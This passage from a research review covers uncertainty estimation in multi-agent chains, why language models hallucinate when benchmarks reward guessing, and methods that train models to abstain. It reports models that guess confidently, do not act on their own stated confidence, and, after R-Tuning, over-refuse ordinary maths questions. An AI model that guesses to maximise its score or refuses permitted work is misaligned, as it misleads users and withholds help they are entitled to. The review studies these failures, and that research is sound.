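Most of the improvement comes from including the earlier agents' uncertainty, and the acceptance ratings usually add less than 0.01. For a chain with full acceptance, the formula reduces to multiplying the agents' confidences. The simple product can therefore rank results well even though it is unreliable as a probability. The method also helped in most tests with token probabilities, but for a chain of Qwen3-14B agents on school mathematics, for example, AUROC fell from 0.715 to 0.677.

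The acceptance ratings track how often agents repeat earlier errors. When an earlier answer was wrong, the next agent repeated the error in 5% of the cases with the lowest ratings and 97% of those with the highest. Agents gave these ratings after writing their answers, so the ratings describe what the agents had done more than they predict it.

On the medical questions, the method took 4.3 seconds per question, only about 0.2 seconds longer than stated confidence. UProp took 11.3 seconds and had an AUROC of 0.650, though it was designed for a single agent.

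The formula's result is doubtful as a probability, and the tests measured only ranking. The formula treats errors in different messages as independent, but copies of one model often make the same mistake. It also ignores whether the messages agree. If an agent with no uncertainty of its own fully accepts ten messages, each with a 10% chance of being wrong, the formula gives a 65% chance of error. That would be far too high if the messages came from independent sources and all gave the same answer.

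### Passing on the alternatives

The next agent can learn from a higher risk score that it should be careful, but not what else might be true. In the founding date example, the note "1998, 60% confident" is better than "1998", but it still leaves out the other date. The agent could write down every alternative with its evidence, but then there would be a growing history to read at later steps.

LProp, which Shi and colleagues published in November 2026, passes on a short list of candidate answers. Each candidate has a weight and a list of numbers derived from the model's activations, which summarise what the first agent knew about it. When new evidence arrives, a small trained network revises the weights. In its general form, the update for candidate *i* is

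$$w_i \propto \bigl[(1-\alpha)\,b_i + \alpha\,p_i\bigr]\,e^{\rho_i}$$

where *b*ᵢ is the inherited weight, *p*ᵢ is the probability that the new evidence alone would suggest, and α sets the balance between them (it is unrelated to the α in the previous method). The network can also raise or lower a single candidate through ρᵢ. Suppose the inherited weights are 0.6 for 1998 and 0.4 for 1989, and a new document suggests 0.2 and 0.8. With α at 0.5 and no further adjustment, the new weights are 0.4 and 0.6. The answer changes to 1989, with an uncertainty of 0.4.

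Shi and colleagues compared LProp with four other methods, including AUQ, which keeps confidence and explanations as text and makes the agent reflect on them before it acts. The first agent formed its candidates from private evidence. The second received the first agent's handoff and then new evidence, but never saw the private evidence. The table gives AUROCs for Qwen3-8B. BoolQ questions are yes-or-no, and HotpotQA questions require facts from more than one Wikipedia article.

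| Question set | SAUP | UProp | AUQ | LProp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 0.590 | 0.558 | 0.704 | 0.796 |
| StrategyQA | 0.507 | 0.462 | 0.601 | 0.687 |
| University and school mathematics | 0.648 | 0.643 | 0.667 | 0.810 |
| HotpotQA | 0.648 | 0.653 | 0.593 | 0.747 |

LProp also had the highest AUROC on all four sets with a second model, Mistral-7B. SAUP and UProp were close to chance on StrategyQA with both models. UProp's result there is well below the average of 0.628 in its own study, which used other models and let agents search for themselves.

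The comparison favours LProp in some respects. Shi and colleagues trained it on questions with known answers, whereas UProp needs no training. LProp also changes the answers, so the methods were not all ranking the same set of right and wrong answers. But LProp is meant to change answers, and on BoolQ it helped Qwen3-8B get 83.1% right, compared with 78.7% for the next best method. Passing on only the candidates' probabilities, or a 128-token text summary, corrected fewer errors than also passing on the activations.

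LProp used 61% fewer tokens than AUQ and 71% fewer than UProp. The saving in time may be smaller, since extracting activations and running the extra network also take time. Like a probe, LProp requires access to the model's activations, and a developer who changes the model may have to retrain the network. The tests used prepared handoffs, so it is unclear how well LProp works in an agent that chooses its own actions over dozens of steps.

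### Predicting whether a whole task will fail

In September 2026, Lin and colleagues posted a review of the field that included tests of some much simpler estimators, but not of SAUP, UProp or similarly elaborate methods. At every step, agents stated how likely the current action was to be right and how likely the whole task was to succeed. The researchers compared three predictors of success: the agent's forecast for the whole task, the running product of its step confidences, and the step number alone.

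| Task and model | Tasks completed | AUROC, stated forecast | AUROC, product of steps | AUROC, step number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-32B | 66% | 0.591 | 0.630 | 0.562 |
| ALFWorld, Qwen3.5-9B | 51% | 0.533 | 0.732 | 0.755 |
| ALFWorld, Llama 3.1 8B | 32% | 0.293 | 0.662 | 0.768 |

In ALFWorld, the number of steps taken predicted failure much better than the agent's own forecasts. Llama's forecasts of success even tended to be higher in runs that failed. Step count works well there because successful runs end early, while failing ones continue towards the limit of 50 steps. The easiest type of chore took 16 steps on average and succeeded 97% of the time, compared with 46 steps and 14% for the hardest.

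On HotpotQA, most runs lasted only three steps, so the step number carried little information. Qwen2.5-32B's forecast had a slightly higher AUROC than the step number, but the difference could be due to chance. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, a stronger model tested on the same questions, the forecast and the product of step confidences both ranked runs clearly better than the step number, which had an AUROC of 0.495. Gemini answered more questions correctly than Qwen, but its forecasts were less well calibrated, with an ECE of 0.248 against 0.125.

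In all four combinations of model and task, forecasts became more overconfident as a run continued. Qwen3.5-9B was underconfident by 12 points on average in the first ten steps of an ALFWorld run and overconfident by 42 points in the last ten. Averaging over all steps partly hides this change because the errors cancel. In contrast, the model's confidence in single steps was too low throughout and furthest below actual success near the end. A developer therefore can't assume that an agent with calibrated step confidence also makes calibrated forecasts, or the reverse.

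Recalibration can hide the fact that a model's forecasts are useless. After the researchers adjusted Llama's forecasts to match its success rate, the expected calibration error (ECE) was below 0.001, but the AUROC was 0.498, meaning the forecasts distinguished successes from failures no better than chance. The adjustment had in effect replaced every forecast with the same number, about 11%.

### When agents repair their errors

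The 20-step calculation assumes that one error ruins the task, but agents can retry a failed search or notice a wrong result, and reasoning models often go back over their own work. Suppose each step has a 2% chance of spoiling correct work and a 10% chance of repairing work that is already wrong. If *e*ₜ is the chance that the work is wrong after step *t*, then

$$e_t = 0.90\,e_{t-1} + 0.02\,(1-e_{t-1})$$

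If the work starts out correct, the chance of error after 20 steps is 15%, compared with 33% without repair. With repair, the chance never exceeds 0.02/(0.02 + 0.10), or 17%, however long the task. If the work instead starts with a 50% chance of being wrong, that chance falls to 19% after 20 steps. In both cases, the chance of error moves toward 17%, where new errors and repairs balance.

In the ALFWorld runs, agents often recovered from their first error but still failed the task. Measured by the length of the remaining route, Qwen3.5-9B got back to where it had been in 60% of cases and Llama in 63%, but only 10% and 8% of their runs with an error succeeded. Runs without an error succeeded about 78% and 71% of the time, going by the published totals. Lin and colleagues attribute the failures to agents using so many steps to recover that they had too few left to finish. Harder tasks probably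 also cause more errors, so the errors themselves may not explain the whole difference. Runs seemed more likely to succeed when the first error came late, but there were only 18 such runs for Qwen3.5-9B and 11 for Llama.

Models are more likely to fix an error when something outside them exposes it. Lin and colleagues' review cites studies from 2024 in which models often failed to correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, and did better when someone showed them where the mistake was. Those models are now old, but LProp's results also suggest this, since its corrections came from new evidence. An agent gets similar feedback when a program fails a test, but it may never see anything that conflicts with a wrong date in its notes.

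In tests by Mei and colleagues, longer reasoning helped more on science questions than on obscure facts, so the balance between making and repairing errors within a single reasoning trace probably depends on the subject. None of the studies in this section measured how often a model repairs an error within one trace. Rising confidence doesn't show that a model has repaired an error, because confidence also tends to rise late in traces that end in a wrong answer.

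Whether a system should interrupt an agent depends on how much interrupting can still improve the outcome. Lin and colleagues define the advantage of an intervention as the expected value of the outcome with it, minus the expected value of continuing without it. Suppose two runs each have a 40% chance of failing, success is worth 1, and asking a person subtracts 0.1. In the first run, the agent may have opened the wrong file, and asking would raise the chance of success from 60% to 90%, for a net gain of 0.2. In the second, it may have sent an email to the wrong person, which asking can't undo, so asking would result in a net loss of 0.1. A rule that interrupts whenever the risk of failure exceeds 30% would interrupt both runs, even though only the first would benefit.

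## Why models guess when they lack the knowledge

Language models often guess when they lack a fact, instead of saying that they don't know. The best-known explanation comes from Kalai and colleagues, who posted it as a preprint in September 2025 and published a revised version in *Nature* in April 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

Their explanation has one part for each main stage of training. In pretraining, a model learns to imitate a huge body of text, which leads it to produce some false statements even if all the text is true. Post-training, which turns this base model into an assistant, could teach it to admit ignorance, but most tests that developers care about give more credit for a guess than for saying "I don't know".

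### Why imitating true text produces false statements

Base models rarely make spelling mistakes, because spelling follows patterns that a model can learn. But some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern. In OpenAI's post about the research, Kalai and colleagues give the example of pet photos labelled with each pet's birthday. No algorithm, however advanced, could learn to predict the birthdays of pets in new photos.

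The proof links writing true statements to judging whether a given statement is true. Suppose a test consists half of true statements drawn from the same source as the training text and half of random false ones. Any language model can take this test if we count a statement as "judged true" when the model gives it a probability above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of plausible false statements. The share of false statements in the model's own writing then satisfies

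$$\text{error rate} \ge 2 \times \text{misjudged share} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

where |*V*| is the number of valid statements and δ measures miscalibration.

The reasoning takes three steps:

1. Suppose the model judges a fraction *a* of the false statements to be true. Each of them has a probability above 1/|*E*|, so together they have a probability of at least *a*. The model will write them at least that often.
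2. Suppose the model judges true statements that make up a fraction *b* of the training text to be false. If the model is calibrated, about the same fraction of its own writing must consist of low-probability statements. True statements can fill at most |*V*|/|*E*| of this, because there are at most |*V*| of them and each has a probability of 1/|*E*| or less. The rest must be false.
3. Adding the two gives an error rate of at least *a* + *b*, minus the two corrections. Since each kind of statement makes up half the test, *a* + *b* is twice the misjudged share.

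A birthday has 364 wrong dates for every right one, so |*V*|/|*E*| is below 1%. If the training text contains nothing about a person's birthday, no judge can tell the right date from a wrong one. The misjudged share is then close to one half, and nearly every date the model writes for such people will be wrong.

Calibration here refers to the probabilities a model assigns to whole statements, not the confidence it expresses in words. δ is the difference between the share of training text and the share of the model's own writing that have a probability above the threshold. Pretraining tends to keep δ small. If the two shares differed, the model could fit its training text better just by scaling all the probabilities above the threshold up or down, and training usually makes such easy improvements.

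### Facts that appear only once

An estimator devised by Alan Turing turns the proof into a numerical prediction. It estimates the chance that the next item will be new as the share of items seen exactly once. Suppose a training set mentions birthdays 100 times, and 20 of those mentions are of people who come up only once. The estimate is then 20%, so about 20% of further questions would concern people whose birthdays the model has never seen.

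Kalai and colleagues conclude from this that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, a base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The errors are mainly about people whose birthdays are missing from the text. The model may have memorised the birthdays that appear once, but the number of these indicates how many others are missing.

The exact bound is looser. With a probability of at least 99%,

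$$\text{error rate} \ge s - \frac{2}{|E|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

where *s* is the share of facts seen once, |*E*| is now the number of wrong answers to each question, and *N* is the number of training examples. With a million examples and *s* at 20%, the guaranteed error rate is only about 8%, even for a perfectly calibrated model. With 100 million it is 18%. The bound is also close to the best possible result, because a calibrated algorithm exists whose error rate in that larger case would be at most 20.1%.

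The theorem assumes that the training text has no errors, that each fact can be written in only one way, and that users' questions resemble those in training. Real data break all three assumptions, which should generally make errors more common. The theorem also assumes that each answer is random and independent of the others. Errors can be less common when answers are related. For example, a model can often infer a person's native language from their place of birth.

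More training text would not necessarily solve the problem. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, study how much probability a model gives to statements that were not in its training text. They assume that true statements are very rare among all possible ones, and that nothing distinguishes an unseen true statement from an unseen false one. If a model then gives 10% of its probability to unseen statements, nearly all of that 10% will go to false ones, regardless of how much text it was trained on. Making the model less calibrated doesn't help either, unless it also stops producing unseen statements.

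The framework's assumptions suit facts without a pattern, such as birthdays, but not subjects like addition, where a model that has learned the rule can write a correct sum it has never seen. The framework also counts a true statement as a hallucination if it never appears in the source of the training text.

Other errors occur because the model is poorly suited to the task. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, it answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. It probably miscounted because it reads tokens such as "D" and "EEP" instead of letters. DeepSeek-R1 counts letters reliably because it spells out the word in its reasoning trace.

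### Why hallucination is not inevitable

The proof applies to models that imitate their training text well, and a model can avoid errors by giving up on imitation. For example, a program could answer a fixed list of questions from a database, do sums with a calculator, and otherwise reply "I don't know". It would never hallucinate, but its output would look nothing like ordinary text, so δ would be large.

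Imitating people who say "I don't know" is not enough to stop a model from guessing. The theorem still holds when the training text contains such replies, and a calibrated base model will reproduce them about as often as people write them. But those replies reflect what the writers didn't know, which may have little to do with what the model failed to learn.

A model can sometimes recognise that it lacks knowledge more easily than it can acquire it. In OpenAI's post, Kalai and colleagues give the example of a small model that knows no Māori. It can simply decline a question in Māori, whereas a model that knows some Māori has to judge whether it knows enough to answer.

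### When guessing pays

Post-training could teach a model to decline, but most tests discourage it. A model that guesses a birthday at random has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point, while one that abstains earns nothing. Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular benchmarks, including GPQA, MMLU-Pro and the programming test SWE-bench. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but under its grading instructions "I don't know" might still score lower than a fair answer with some false details.

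A penalty for wrong answers changes the best strategy. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer costs *L* points and an abstention earns 0. An answer with probability *p* of being right has an expected score of

$$p - L(1-p)$$

which is above zero only when

$$p > \frac{L}{1+L}$$

With a penalty of 1, a model should answer only if it is more than 50% likely to be right. A penalty of 3 raises the threshold to 75%, and a penalty of 9 raises it to 90%. (The preprint gives a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but its formula gives 3.) Without a penalty the threshold is zero, so a model should always guess.

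OpenAI's results on SimpleQA show how much the choice of scoring matters. The older model o4-mini answered 24% of the questions correctly, got 75% wrong and abstained on 1%. For gpt-5-thinking-mini, the figures were 22%, 26% and 52%. The table converts these results into points per 100 questions:

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Answer only if more likely to be right than | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
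|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 22 | 24 |
| 1 | 50% | −4 | −51 |
| 3 | 75% | −56 | −201 |
| 9 | 90% | −212 | −651 |

Per 100 questions, o4-mini gave two more right answers than the other model and 49 more wrong ones. It therefore ranks higher on accuracy alone, but if a right answer earns one point, a penalty of more than about 0.04 points per wrong answer reverses the ranking.

Abstaining on every question would score 0. At a penalty of 1, even gpt-5-thinking-mini scored below that, because only 46% of the answers it gave were right. Neither model was told about these penalties, so the table doesn't show how they would have behaved if they had been. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA*, most of the questions had to make GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 hallucinate to be included in the test, which helps explain the low scores.

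### Telling models about the penalty

For the *Nature* article, the researchers told four models how they would be scored. Gemini 3 Pro Preview, GPT-5.2, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, all since replaced by newer models, answered the 4,326 SimpleQA questions with penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9 and, for comparison, without any scoring rule. The notes that accompany the code, *Reproducing the experiments for the paper "Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivises hallucinations"*, describe this design.

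All four models responded to the penalty by abstaining more often as the threshold rose, but they overestimated how often they were right and still answered too often. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) reports that at thresholds of 75% and 90%, every model scored worse than it would have by always abstaining. This means that fewer than 75% of each model's answers were right at the first threshold, and fewer than 90% at the second.

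The researchers also tried a simple consistency check, in which the system asks each question twice and replies "I don't know" if the two answers disagree. This check can only lower accuracy, because it discards some right answers and can't add any. Suppose it removes ten wrong answers and four right ones from every 100. Accuracy falls by four points, but a score that subtracts one point for each wrong answer rises by six. A developer who is judged on accuracy therefore has a reason not to use the check.

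In other tests, models barely responded to penalties. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) tested 11 leading models on school mathematics, medical questions and graduate-level science, with penalties of 1 to 100 points for a wrong answer. The models typically abstained on less than 1% of the questions and got more than 10% wrong. At a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is more than 99% likely to be right. A model that always answers and is right 90% of the time would lose an average of 9.1 points per question.

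*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) likewise found that models kept answering as penalties rose, even when the prompt told them to use their confidence to decide. Using an external rule to apply the optimal threshold to the models' stated confidence improved their scores. So at least part of the problem was that the models did not act on the confidence they reported.

These results partly conflict. The four models in the *Nature* article did abstain more under higher penalties. This may be because they were newer, or because SimpleQA tests obscure facts, where ignorance is easier to recognise than a mistake in reasoning. The wording of the rule may also matter.

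### When abstention is only a response to wording

Moon examined the effect of wording in 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, taken from different stages of post-training, and in eight other models with up to 32 billion. The basic prompt gave the threshold and said how the model would be scored. A second version added a line telling the model to reply with only its answer or "I abstain". The table shows how often models abstained on 500 factual questions:

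| Model | Rule only, 50% threshold | Rule only, 90% | With added line, 50% | With added line, 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the 12 versions | 24% | 19% | 93% | 92% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 80% | 68% | 97% | 98% |
| Tulu 3 8B | 8% | 3% | 82% | 78% |
| Qwen3-14B | 19% | 19% | 63% | 66% |
| Phi-4 | 17% | 14% | 38% | 41% |

The added line had a very large effect, but the threshold had almost none. With the rule alone, the 12 versions abstained slightly less when the threshold was higher. With the added line, they abstained so often at the 50% threshold that there was little room for an increase. This doesn't explain the small changes for Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, however.

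Some decisions were also inconsistent. A model that declines a question at a 50% threshold shouldn't answer it at 90%, unless the stated threshold changes its estimate of being right. One version of OLMo 3 broke this rule on about 40% of the questions.

Moon then showed the model its own answer, stated the probability that the answer was right, and asked whether to give it or abstain, so the model didn't have to estimate its own confidence. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, the 12 versions averaged 0.04. They scored 0.18 when the prompt described the situation without an actual question and answer. Qwen3-14B scored 0.46 with its own answer shown, yet the threshold hardly affected how often it abstained on ordinary questions. Its ability to apply a threshold to a stated probability didn't carry over to its own uncertainty.

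A rule applied outside the models made better use of what they knew. Moon recalibrated P(True), the probability that a model assigns to its answer being true, and accepted an answer only if the recalibrated estimate was above the threshold. At a 50% threshold, the rule accepted answers to 46% of the questions, and 71% of those answers were right. At 75%, it accepted answers to 17% of the questions, and 82% of those were right. But when Moon calibrated the rule on trivia and applied it at the 75% threshold to a different set of factual questions, the rule scored worse than always abstaining.

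These open models are much weaker than the four in the *Nature* article, so their failure to use thresholds may not extend to leading models. Moon's results still show that if a model abstains more often after its prompt is changed, this is weak evidence that it is taking into account its chance of being right.

### Whether new scoring rules would help

Kalai and colleagues propose adding stated thresholds to the main benchmarks instead of creating more tests specifically for hallucination. They argue that a developer gains little from doing well on one honesty test if the same behaviour lowers the model's score on many better-known tests.

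One objection is that any particular penalty is arbitrary, since the harm from a wrong answer depends on how the answer is used. A reply is that stating the threshold makes the grading fair even if the number is arbitrary, as in exams that tell students how many marks they lose for a wrong answer. A single model could then also be the best at every threshold. If the penalty is hidden, which model scores best depends on how large the penalty is, because higher penalties favor models that guess less.

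*Measuring Language Model Hallucinations Through Distributional Correctness* (2025) accepts the argument about incentives but objects to scoring only a single response. Suppose the right answer is A and two models both answer B, but one gave A a probability of 45% and the other 1%. They get the same score, although the first was much closer to the truth. Kalai and colleagues prefer to judge behaviour because the same answer can be phrased in so many ways that its total probability is hard to calculate. They also point out that stating a probability with every answer would sound unnatural. A threshold discards information, but it tests the choice between answering and abstaining, which is what matters to a user who sees only the result.

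The failures with stated penalties raise a more practical doubt about the proposal. Mohamadi and colleagues argue that a prompt can't override training that rewards any answer over none. This suggests that new test instructions will achieve little until training changes too, though it doesn't refute the proposal, which is meant to change what developers train for.

Reinforcement learning shows the link between scoring and guessing most clearly, because the scoring rule directly shapes the model and usually gives zero for both a wrong answer and an abstention. Zeng and colleagues found that reasoning models rarely decline factual questions, which fits this explanation. However, their distilled model showed nearly the whole drop in abstention before any reinforcement learning of its own. It may have picked up the habit of answering from the traces of DeepSeek-R1, which had gone through reinforcement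 learning.

It is harder to show that public leaderboards make developers build models that guess. OpenAI released gpt-5-thinking-mini even though it was slightly less accurate on SimpleQA than o4-mini, so leaderboard scores don't determine every release decision. Incentives also can't explain every error. A model that fails to use a fact it has, as in the car wash example, may give a wrong answer without any internal sign that it is guessing.

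### How familiar names switch off "I can't answer"

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) describes part of the mechanism that determines whether Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that newer ones have since replaced, answers a question. When a user asks a question, internal features that lead the model to say it can't answer are active by default. Other features, which respond to familiar names, suppress them.

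When the researchers asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, the familiar name switched off the default and the model answered basketball. When they asked about Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name, the default stayed on and the model declined to answer. The researchers then artificially activated the "known answer" features, and the model answered that Batkin plays chess. This shows that the features influence whether the model answers.

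The mechanism can fail when a model recognises a name but lacks the particular fact. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous paper on image recognition that Karpathy did not write. The name was probably familiar enough to suppress the model's default of declining to answer, although it couldn't recall a suitable title. Models usually know more about people who appear often in their training text, so familiarity is a useful shortcut, but it doesn't guarantee that a model knows a particular detail.

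### A late correction that is often too weak

*The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, September 2026) looked for the parts of a model that determine whether it answers or abstains. It tested ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on answerable and unanswerable questions. The unanswerable questions either had no known answer or came with a text that lacked the necessary information.

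Just before the model writes its first token, the researchers compare the score of the most likely token that would begin an answer with that of the most likely token that would begin an admission of ignorance:

$$\Delta = z_{\text{answer}} - z_{\text{abstain}}$$

The sign of Δ predicts whether the model will answer (positive) or abstain (negative), and this prediction was correct in 97.6% of cases. Δ also separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUROC of 0.81, so the models had much of the information needed to tell them apart. But Δ was zero or higher for 27% of the unanswerable questions.

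To find the parts responsible, the researchers attached an adjustable gate to each component of the network. They trained the gates to raise Δ on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones, first with pressure to keep all the gates open and then with pressure to close them. They classed a component as promoting answers if its gate stayed open despite the pressure to close, and as promoting abstention if its gate stayed closed despite the pressure to open. A median of 5.2% of components fell into either class.

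The components that promote answers tend to come earlier in the network, so a preference for answering builds up before the abstention components act, and these are often too weak to reverse it. Strengthening the abstention components up to threefold reduced answers to unanswerable questions by about a third, but it also raised the share of answerable questions that the models declined from 32% to 42%. Even strengthening them a thousandfold didn't eliminate answers to unanswerable questions.

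These labels oversimplify what the components do. Removing the components that promote answers made the models switch from abstaining to answering much more often than the reverse. Nguyen and colleagues explain that removing them also damages the model's ability to distinguish answerable questions from unanswerable ones.

A small classifier that read the individual components made the right decision 81% of the time, 12 percentage points more often than using the sign of Δ. It also declined only 13% of answerable questions, down from 32%. The models therefore contained useful information that was lost when the network combined the components into one preference.

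The two accounts differ on whether abstaining or answering comes first. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, abstention is the default and recognition turns it off, while in the open models a preference for answering builds up first and abstention follows as a correction. Differences in training or in the questions could explain this. Anthropic's examples concern facts about particular people. Nguyen and colleagues studied questions that nobody could answer from the information given, and did not test wrong answers to answerable questions. The circuit they describe may therefore explain little about why a model makes up a person's birthday.

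### Teaching a model facts it doesn't have

Post-training can also encourage guessing when the example answers contain facts the model never learned in pretraining, because this trains the model to state things it has no basis for. Zorik Gekhman and co-authors tested this in 2024 in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* They first checked which facts a PaLM 2 model had already learned, then trained it on sets of questions with different proportions of new facts.

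The model learned the new facts more slowly than it learned to answer questions whose answers it already knew. As it learned the new facts, it made more mistakes about facts it had known before. Stopping the training early avoided most of these added mistakes, because by then the model had learned the question format but few of the new facts. Kalai and colleagues cite this work as evidence that such training can reduce hallucination at first and increase it later.

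The content of the unfamiliar training examples matters as well as their number. Katie Kang and co-authors found that models answer unfamiliar questions by imitating the answers in their unfamiliar training examples. When those answers were confident, the model guessed in a similar style, but when the researchers changed them to "I don't know", the model learned to say that instead.

*How do language models learn facts?* (Zucchet et al., 2025) later tested this with invented biographies, so the researchers had full control over what a model had seen. Fine-tuning a model on new people quickly damaged its memory of the people it had already learned about. The models began to give overconfident answers about unseen people at about the same time as they learned facts about the people in their training data. These results support the 2024 finding, though the models were small and the biographies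 much simpler than real text.

Preference training, like training on new facts, can increase a model's confidence without adding knowledge. Moon compared successive training stages of four open models and found that preference training raised overconfidence on multiple-choice questions by 9 percentage points on average, while accuracy hardly changed. A temperature adjustment removed most of this increase, so preference training had mainly made the probabilities more extreme. The adjustment corrects the confidence figures but doesn't teach the model to say "I don't know".

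## Training models to say they do not know

Developers can train a model to abstain by putting "I don't know" into the example answers it imitates, or by rewarding an abstention more than a wrong answer in reinforcement learning. Both approaches need questions the model can't answer, but nobody has a list of the facts a model failed to learn. The training text is too large to check by hand, and a model doesn't retain everything in it.

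### Finding out what a model doesn't know

The usual substitute is to ask the model each training question and label the question "unknown" if the answer is wrong. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) samples 256 answers to each question and labels it unknown only if all of them are wrong.

Lucky guesses can make these labels wrong. A model that picks a birthday at random is right 0.3% of the time on a single attempt, but 256 attempts include the right date about half the time. The question then counts as known. On a test with four options, even eight random guesses include the right one 90% of the time.

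Using a single answer to label a fact as known or unknown causes the opposite error, because a model can store a fact and still fail to retrieve it on one attempt. Training on the resulting "unknown" label teaches the model to withhold the fact. Sampling more answers makes this error rarer but counts more lucky guesses as knowledge.

Labels also become outdated, because training changes which questions the model can answer. Wei and colleagues gave a model extra reward for abstaining on questions they had labelled unknown before training. On CRAG, a set of factual questions, the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones was 32.7 points with the extra reward and 37.2 without it. They attribute the lower score to the fixed labels, which is plausible, but they didn't test updated labels. *Purging the Gray Zone* (2026) uses signals inside the model instead of labelling by correctness.

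Invented names offer a cleaner test, since no model can have learned facts about something that doesn't exist. *PhantomBench* (2026) found that models' behaviour on non-existent concepts reliably predicts their behaviour on rare real ones. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) uses pairs of questions that differ only in whether the name is real or fictional, so the rest of the wording gives no clue to which is which. The ideal replies still differ a little. A model should doubt that an invented person exists, but if it doesn't know a real person's birthday, it should say so without doubting that the person exists.

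Events that happen after a model's training data ends are real, but the model has no information about them. *LLMLagBench* (2025) found that Gemma 3 4B refused only 13% of questions about such events, while Gemini 2.5 Flash refused 99%. Google made both models, which it has since replaced, so the difference probably reflects their post-training. Answers to these questions can be hard to grade. For example, if asked when the boxer George Foreman died, a model whose training data ended before March 2025 may reasonably reply that he is alive.

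According to *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025), a model's knowledge can also extend a few months past the cutoff date its developer gives. And a model could pass the test just by comparing an event's date with the cutoff. *Parallel Universes for Temporal Evaluation and Knowledge Updating in LLMs* (2026) guards against this by including invented events from both sides of a stated cutoff in its training examples, so a model that only compared dates would abstain on the later events but make up answers about the earlier ones.

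### Imitating "I don't know"

*R-Tuning* (2023) was an influential early method, tested on models with 3 to 13 billion parameters. It divided training questions by whether the model answered them correctly. The main version kept the correct answer to each question and added a statement of certainty or uncertainty. A variant replaced the answers to questions the model got wrong with refusals. Later studies often use the name R-Tuning for this kind of replacement.

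Models trained this way tend to refuse far too often on questions unlike those in training. Wei and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on CRAG with R-Tuning, then tested it on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. It abstained on 91.3% of them and got 2.4% right, compared with 83.0% before training. An and Xu (2025), in *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward*, used R-Tuning to train Llama 3 8B on ParaRel, a set of fill-in-the-blank facts. Its accuracy fell from 48.8% to 40.5% on ParaRel, from 68.4% to 26.3% on trivia, and from 65.3% to 14.6% on school science. Both studies tested R-Tuning for comparison with their own methods, so they may not have found its best settings, but settings alone are unlikely to explain drops this large.

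One reason may be that the model learns how unknown questions are usually worded. *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (2025) trained models on questions about a robot's surroundings, where the right decision depends on what the robot has seen. Simple classifiers that read only the question did as well as the trained models, and words such as "who" and "design" had disproportionate influence. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) also traces excessive abstention mainly to supervised training rather than reinforcement learning.

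### Rewards with three outcomes

In reinforcement learning, the developer chooses a reward for each outcome, and these rewards set an answer threshold just as penalties do in a test. Let *R* be the reward for a right answer, *A* for an abstention and *W* for a wrong answer. Abstaining pays when the chance *p* of being right satisfies

$$p < \frac{A-W}{R-W}$$

Wei and colleagues give a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer, so a model should answer only when its chance of being correct is above 50%. Raising the reward for abstaining to 0.3 raises this threshold to 1.3/2, or 65%. A model with a 60% chance of being correct gets an average reward of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 for answering. This is more than 0 but less than 0.3, so the model should answer under the original rewards and abstain under the new ones.

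Most of these studies use an algorithm called GRPO, which samples several responses to the same question and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer −1 and an abstention 0. If eight responses include one right answer, four wrong ones and three abstentions, the average reward is −3/8, so the abstentions are above average and become more likely. With four right answers and one wrong one, the average is +3/8 and the abstentions become less likely. If the reward treated abstentions as wrong answers, training would never make them more likely.

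For Llama 3.1 8B with retrieved documents, three-outcome training lowered the share of wrong answers on CRAG from 43.5% to 19.4% and raised the share of right answers from 48.8% to 56.6%. A two-outcome reward produced more right answers (60.3%) but also more wrong ones (39.5%). Without documents, the three-outcome model's share of wrong answers fell from 44.5% to 16.3%, but its share of right answers also fell slightly, from 40.1% to 38.7%. The increase in right answers therefore seems to come from better use of the documents.

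Wei and colleagues tried rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5 for abstaining and concluded that 0 is best. But they scored the models by subtracting wrong answers from right ones, so an abstention also counted as 0 in the evaluation. If an abstention is worth half a point to the user, the model trained with a reward of 0.5 scores higher on their data, by 51.6 points to 49.2.

Mohamadi and colleagues vary the penalty for a wrong answer instead, in a method they call Reinforced Hesitation. They trained one copy of Qwen3-1.7B for each penalty on MedMCQA, a set of short medical questions. They then tested the copies on new MedMCQA questions and on MedQA, which has much longer descriptions of patients:

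| Penalty | Threshold | MedMCQA answered | Right when answering | MedQA answered | Right when answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 100% | 50.1% | 100% | 52.5% |
| 1 | 50% | 54% | 59.3% | 76% | 56.6% |
| 2 | 67% | 21% | 75.5% | 26% | 72.8% |
| 5 | 83% | 7% | 87.0% | 6% | 85.7% |

The answers became more reliable as the penalty rose, but at a penalty of 5 the model gave only about 6 right answers per 100 MedMCQA questions instead of 50. That may suit a system that passes unanswered questions to a doctor, but not one that has to answer patients itself.

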